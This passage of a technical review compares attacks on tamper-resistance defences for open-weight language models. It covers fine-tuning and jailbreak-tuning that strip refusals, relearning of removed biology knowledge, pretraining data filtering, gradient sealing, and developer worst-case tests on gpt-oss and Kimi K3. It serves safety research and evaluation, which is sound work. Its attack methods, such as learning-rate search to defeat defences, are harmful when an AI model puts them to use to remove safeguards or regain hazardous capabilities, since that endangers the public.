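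Qi, Wei and colleagues want designers of such defences to specify which attacks a defence should withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, has to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The researchers don't conclude that the defences are worthless.

### Searching for the strongest attack

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, gives the attacker much more freedom. They attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among the attacks that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth.

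Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains a model to comply when a request is placed inside a certain kind of jailbreak prompt. Its average score was 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

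Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had average harmfulness scores between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. This group includes models that had only been pretrained, so ordinary refusal training evidently has very little effect after a well-executed attack. Results for smaller models were more mixed. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after attack and its pretrained version 0.84, but in the Llama 3 family the instruction-tuned models were more harmful than the pretrained ones, apparently because they wrote better answers. Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

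Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences with their designers' default settings and attacked them in the same way. Booster, SDD and two others ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most damage before any attack, cutting MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from around 40% to 7–9%, yet harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. (The CTRL model often just repeated an answer from the examples in the prompt, so it may know more than its score suggests.)

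The TAR model released by its designers did better, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. It was also much less capable, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It failed to give an option letter in 22% of its answers, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%.

Some of these methods were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a smaller attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Under that attack, tuning Booster's settings lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tried, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. How safe a protected model looks therefore depends heavily on the size of the attack used to test it.

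### SDD under larger attacks

In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, which used at most 100 harmful examples, the SDD model's harmfulness rate stayed at 0% and its general ability dropped sharply.

Zloczower and colleagues used 90 times as many examples, and harmfulness rose in all 12 SDD runs, including the three on Llama-2-7B-chat. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the SDD model's final StrongREJECT score was at most 0.013 below the undefended model's. These results are inconclusive because a model can score high on StrongREJECT after losing much of its knowledge. The TamperBench result is stronger evidence against SDD because the limit on lost accuracy rules out such cases, and SDD still made almost no difference on two models.

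The larger number of examples can't by itself explain the disagreement, because more harmful training should ruin the model more thoroughly if SDD works as intended. The search over settings is a more likely explanation, since it lets an attacker find a way to teach harmful answers without disturbing much else. Chen and colleagues' harmfulness rate also counts only the most harmful answers, which may contribute to the disagreement, and the newer models may respond differently to the defence.

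Other groups' versions of SDD could also be weaker than the original, although Zloczower and colleagues used the designers' code and Hossain and colleagues used the designers' settings. I still think the two results together are enough to reject SDD as a durable defence. None of these groups tested SEAM, the self-destruction defence with the best evidence from its own designers, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

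### How quickly models relearn

Rosati and colleagues compared earlier defences by counting the fine-tuning steps needed to raise a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 60%. They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the various methods had made worse at this benchmark. They fine-tuned each version with three random seeds and five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. The table gives averages over the seeds. Apart from RepNoise and TAR, the methods listed are meant to make a model unlearn or suppress harmful material.

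| Method | Accuracy before attack | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at five times that rate | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 40 | 30 |
| SimNPO | 34% | over 510 | 63 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 | 66 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | over 510 | 73 | 43 |
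| GradDiff | 23% | over 510 | 223 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine methods look durable. Their average accuracy was still below 60% after 510 steps, apparently the limit of the test, and TAR's was only 31%. At five times that rate, most of them failed in well under 100 steps. An attacker who tries several rates needs at most 66 steps.

TAR's designers had claimed it could resist as many as 5,000 steps. The comparison is rough because steps in different experiments can contain different numbers of examples, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. TAR still did best by this measure, taking between six and seven times as many steps as the unmodified model. The attack also did more than restore what the methods had removed, because the unmodified model started at 48% and had to learn something new to pass 60%.

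GradDiff averaged 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248. Three runs would give those figures if two passed 60% at around step 80 and the third ran to the limit of 510. In that case, a single run could have made GradDiff look six times as durable with one seed as with another.

The SpecDef researchers had a reason to show that earlier methods fail, since they were proposing a replacement. But some of them had also developed RepNoise, which did no better than the rest. Their tests used ordinary fine-tuning, and Qi, Wei and colleagues had already reached similar conclusions about two of the methods.

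### Judging self-destruction by capability

Judging a self-destruction defence requires capability scores from before the attack and throughout it. Harmfulness scores aren't enough, because a rise doesn't show that the defence has failed, and a low score may mean that the model is still refusing rather than that the defence has worked as designed. The scores from before the attack are needed because a defence can damage a model that nobody has attacked.

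Combining everything into a single number can hide this. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and summarised each run with a *tamper resistance integral*:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the scores make sense only with it. The integral is a better measure than a test at the end of the attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50.

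For self-destruction, though, the product of safety and capability can rank models wrongly. Suppose an attack quickly reduces a defended model to guessing on every test, with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25. The product is 0.19. If the attack makes an undefended model both dangerous and useful, with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.6, the product is 0.24. The undefended model would count as more resistant, even though it is the one the attacker wants.

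The integral also gives a model credit for safety when it merely lacks hazardous knowledge. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model without any special defence, came first with 0.358. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, slightly below a Llama 3 defended with latent adversarial training, at 0.321. TAR came last with 0.145. Its average capability was only 0.144, and its average safety of 0.917 corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. A model that had merely lost its knowledge would score around 25% by guessing, so the TAR model probably often failed to answer in the required format, the same problem that Hossain and colleagues found.

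For a self-destruction defence, it would be better to report the highest harmfulness at any point on the curve where the model still has at least, say, 90% of its original capability. Hossain and colleagues use this rule to choose among attack settings, and here it would be applied to every saved version of the model.

### Are these curves a picture of λ falling?

The curves of Zloczower and colleagues could be read as showing the mixing coefficient falling from 1 towards 0 as training continues. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, seven models with different weights ended up almost equally harmful, as if they had all approached the same kind of harmful solution. A defence that holds for a while and then fails would also resemble the plateau and drop in the worked example for Assumption 1.

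But the horizontal axis of the curves shows training tokens, not distance in weight space. At the highest learning rate, the weights can move up to about ten times as far on the same tokens as at the lowest. Each defended model also starts from its own weights, so each has its own line through weight space. The VAA run on Qwen3 is hard to reconcile with this account because harmfulness fell after its peak. A model moving steadily towards a near-optimal harmful one shouldn't become less harmful near the end.

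The shape of the curves also depends on the training schedule. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 337 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve. Fifteen of their 21 measurements fall within those 337 steps. The learning rates of the first 104 steps add up to only about 16 steps at the peak rate. The horizontal axis is also logarithmic, which stretches out the early part of the run. So a long flat section on the left of the plot could appear even if the model had no plateau in weight space, and an attacker with a shorter schedule might get through it much faster.

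The right-hand side has the opposite problem, because a curve may level off there when the weights have almost stopped moving, even if $\lambda$ has not reached zero. If the learning-rate schedule ends at zero, as is usual, the third epoch accounts for only about 7% of the total learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues report only the models' behaviour, not how far the weights moved.

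## When the harmful knowledge is missing from the starting model

Most of the attacks described so far brought out abilities the starting model already had. The relearning tests probably did too, since RMU, TAR and similar methods seem to have left much of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. But if a developer keeps all material on a subject out of the training data, the attacker has to teach the subject to the model.

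### Is the harmful model further away?

In the two-weight example, the original model is at (2, 1) and the harmful one is at (6, 9). Suppose the original lacks the necessary knowledge, and the near-optimal harmful model is instead at (18, 33), in the same direction but four times as far away. An attack that stops at (3, 3) has covered a sixteenth of the distance instead of a quarter, and $\lambda$ is 0.94 instead of 0.75. Assumption 1 allows either position because Chen and colleagues define the harmful model by its accuracy, not its position.

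Fine-tuning probably has to move the weights further when the starting model lacks the harmful knowledge. Refusal is a single habit that covers many prompts, which is why Qi and colleagues could change a model's answers to hundreds of new requests with ten examples. Facts don't generalise like that, so a model that has learned how one virus spreads still has to learn about the next one separately. Rosati and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves only a short distance to cover, but their argument is much weaker if the pretraining data left out the subject.

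When a model has more to learn, its weights don't necessarily have to move proportionally farther. For example, a hundred changes of length 1, all at right angles to each other, move the weights a total distance of only 10. The number of training steps isn't a reliable measure of distance either, because steps can partly cancel out.

A proper test needs two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data covered the subject of the harmful task. Researchers would train both until they did equally well on the task, then measure how far each model's weights had moved. Suitable pairs exist, but nobody appears to have published this measurement. The available evidence is about training time.

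Even proof that the knowledge is absent would not guarantee a slow attack, according to Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They construct a model that contains no information about the harmful data, by two different measures, yet acquires the capability in one gradient step. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and holds no information about an attacker's target of 5. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$ and a learning rate of 1, one step moves the weight to exactly 5, because the attacker's data supply the target. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also show that the order of the training data can change recovery time while the information in the weights stays the same. Recovery time therefore needs to be measured directly, even when the knowledge is known to be absent.

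### Deep Ignorance

In the largest such experiment on language models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data.

The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms and passed the rest, about 92%, without further checks. A small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

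For the strongly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document, 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. For the weakly filtered model, they used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced the share removed to 5.0%. They saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

The missing knowledge was hard to measure with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in the relearning experiments. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model has to assign a high probability to the right answer without seeing the other options. On that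 test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

For the main attack, the researchers trained the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms, so the attacker had the kind of text that the filter had removed. The attack made two passes through the data, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran it four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models protected after pretraining, and for more than ten times as long.

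The main alternative to filtering the training data was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid that protection, but models trained on filtered data learned nothing about biological threats from it. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

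O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong information and added the false versions to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

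The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Their expectation is plausible for obscure laboratory knowledge, but much less so for subjects that textbooks cover.

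### Other measurements of the same protection

Rosati and colleagues ran the relearning test described in the previous section on the strongly filtered model and got a far less impressive result. At the highest learning rate, the model's WMDP-Bio score passed 60% after about 126 steps. At the next rate down, a third of that, the score rose only from 41% to 48% over the full 510 steps. Every other defence in the comparison, apart from their own SpecDef, failed within about 70 steps at that lower rate, so filtering still looks like the most durable of the earlier methods.

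The comparison isn't fair, however, because the other defences all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas the filtered model belongs to a family that had much less training and performs worse than open models of similar size. Rosati and colleagues also note that the unfiltered twin has an effective learning-rate floor at the rate where the filtered model made so little progress. Some of the apparent durability may come from a base model that learns slowly at low rates. Step counts for the twin would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

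It is harder to explain why the model resisted attack for 10,000 steps in one group's tests but failed after 126 in the other's. The learning rate may be one reason. O'Brien and colleagues report attacks at only one rate, which lies between the two above, and earlier defences also looked durable until somebody raised the rate. The scoring could matter as well. The starting score of 41% suggests that the relearning test included questions that a model can answer from the options alone. If so, some of the rise to 60% could reflect better guessing rather than relearned biology. Until someone runs the higher learning rate on the curated questions, it would be unwise to quote 10,000 steps as the model's durability.

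A third measurement, from Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), gives an even smaller number. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of four sizes on data with the most medical 20% removed, along with an unfiltered twin of each. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted new papers as well as its twin did. At every size, this took 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, about the length of one novel.

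They also tested a way to make the attack take longer. Every 50 pretraining steps, they took one step of *gradient ascent* on some of the removed documents, which raises the model's loss on medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to catch up with the unfiltered twin.

| Weights in the model | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering plus gradient ascent |
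|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU, applied after pretraining, adds little to the attacker's work. Gradient ascent during pretraining multiplies that work by three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, and it hardly affects how well the model predicts other text. This result should be more reliable than most because the attacker used the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

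Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. The advantage also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the loss on correct answers to medical exam questions. By the end of a longer attack, the models with gradient ascent did no worse on these than the ones with token filtering, although they had needed about nine times as many tokens to catch up on PubMed papers. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, so PubMed loss is probably an imperfect guide to what it knows about medicine. For the same reason, plain filtering may work better than its 100,000-token result suggests.

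The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities, but the model has no unfiltered twin, so nobody knows how good it would have been without filtering. The study therefore pretrains its own protein models with different levels of filtering, to measure how much compute it takes to recover the lost abilities.

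Such comparisons are expensive because each version needs its own pretraining run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method, GRAM, that produces versions of a model with and without a capability from a single run, and reports that the restricted versions closely match models trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the restricted version and keep the full one for trusted users.

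### Ignorance is not refusal

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

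O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may not add much for someone who has to find the right paper first. But a model that can search the web, read what it finds and apply it to the user's problem is considerably more useful than a set of abstracts. The prompt changes the model's behaviour without moving its weights, so no distance in weight space protects against this.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can block precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Most of the requests in the earlier attack experiments,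 such as those for insults, scams or threats, depend on these general tendencies, so filtering probably would not block them.

### Closing the route to new knowledge

Few developers will pretrain a model again because of one dangerous subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to make a finished model resist learning something it doesn't know. Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of unwanted answers in the current model. An attacker cares about the next step of training. If $S$ is the model's score on the forbidden subject and $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, one small step changes the score by about

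$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\nabla S\cdot g$$

The current value of $S$ doesn't appear in this expression, so a model can score zero on a subject and still learn it quickly.

One experiment tested this with TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors. The starting model had never seen the facts about 20 of these authors. Four unlearning methods were used to train it to suppress some of the facts, and a simulated attacker then taught it others. The suppression did not prevent the model from learning the attacker's facts. The score for reproducing them rose from 0.032 to 0.257 in the model trained with RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 in the model trained with NPO, another unlearning method.

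*Gradient sealing* targets the network's activation functions. The simplest of these, ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so a unit receiving one passes no training signal back. The defender first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample material from the forbidden subject to see which units respond most. The defender then trains the original weights so that those units receive strongly negative inputs whenever the subject comes up, while preserving the model's other abilities.

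A preliminary experiment supports the choice of units but also shows that the model can do most of its learning through others. The units that changed most in the trial run also tended to change most in the later attack, with a rank correlation of 0.62. When Li and colleagues completely blocked training through the top 10% of these units, the model learned 24% less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking the same number of random units had less effect.

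The full method, which trains the model instead of just blocking its updates, resisted new learning better than the unlearning methods on both TOFU and WMDP. But the seal can't be perfect in most current language models, because they use smoother functions than ReLU. The slope of SiLU, a common choice, is about 0.93 at an input of 1 and −0.03 at −5. AdamW would also weaken the seal, because its steps barely depend on the size of the gradient. A more basic worry is that the method, like SpecDef, leaves the attacker with every weight it changed, and Rosati and colleagues' result about reversible defences makes it risky to rely on a blocked gradient. A convincing test would include attackers who know which units the defender sealed.

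### What OpenAI's attack on its own model added

A developer can attack its own model before release to see how dangerous it becomes, rather than try to prevent attacks. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, using the company's own reinforcement learning methods to simulate the well-funded attacker described earlier. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

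For biology, they rewarded the model for solving expert-level problems with the help of a web browser. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the attacked version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The attacked version still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

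The attacked version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading closed models, on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions. On harder, professional-level puzzles it improved slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, no model succeeded without hints. Other techniques, such as letting the model choose between several possible next moves, added no more than four points. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with security.

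Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The hacking version had little to gain from either, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely helped with them. These results fit the distinction between the two kinds of attack, since bringing out existing ability was easy and adding new ability was hard, even with one of the best training systems in the world. They are less conclusive about missing knowledge, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and more of it was likely to bring diminishing returns.

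Wallace and colleagues didn't try O'Brien and colleagues' attack of continuing to pretrain the model on the removed documents. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. As a rough comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much by adding biology data back. It could just as well mean that halving the data is too weak, because a model that reads something ten times instead of twenty will probably still learn it.

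OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked versions did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field, and the company released the model, partly because other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues tested those other models without fine-tuning them, so the comparison overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than what is already public, could still eventually produce a dangerous model.

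### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

No developer or government institute appears to have published a comparable fine-tuning test of a model released in 2026, though government institutes do test the abilities of open models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test measured how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

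Such a score can go out of date quickly, as Moonshot showed three months later. According to Kimi's launch announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same base model as K3 with much more training after pretraining. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks. A version with the additional training solved 90.5%, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

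This result is very different from OpenAI's, where training specifically for hacking achieved almost nothing. Moonshot used far more computing than most attackers could afford, and the two companies' tests aren't comparable. But K3's weights were public, so any organisation with similar resources could have tried the same thing. A worst-case test that assumes a budget of a few million dollars would not cover such an attacker.

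Moonshot did not release the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks. As Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the rise in hacking ability to security-related text in a late stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding material. The released model still solved 81.0% of the tasks, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain over K3.

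Unlike Deep Ignorance, Moonshot applied its filtering after the original pretraining, to a model that already had some hacking ability. Hacking is also harder to separate from harmless skills than facts about pathogens are, because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same understanding as fixing it. A filter that leaves in general coding will therefore leave in a lot of what an attacker needs. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models.

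The weights have been public since early November 2026, but nobody appears to have measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing 9.5 points, which would halve the model's failure rate from 19% to 9.5%. Moonshot could run an unusually clean experiment, because only it has the 90.5% version, which is otherwise the same model. Outsiders could still train the released model on security tasks and measure how much training it needs to pass 90%. An attacker might not bother, since Moonshot reports that an open model from its rival DeepSeek already scores 85.7%.
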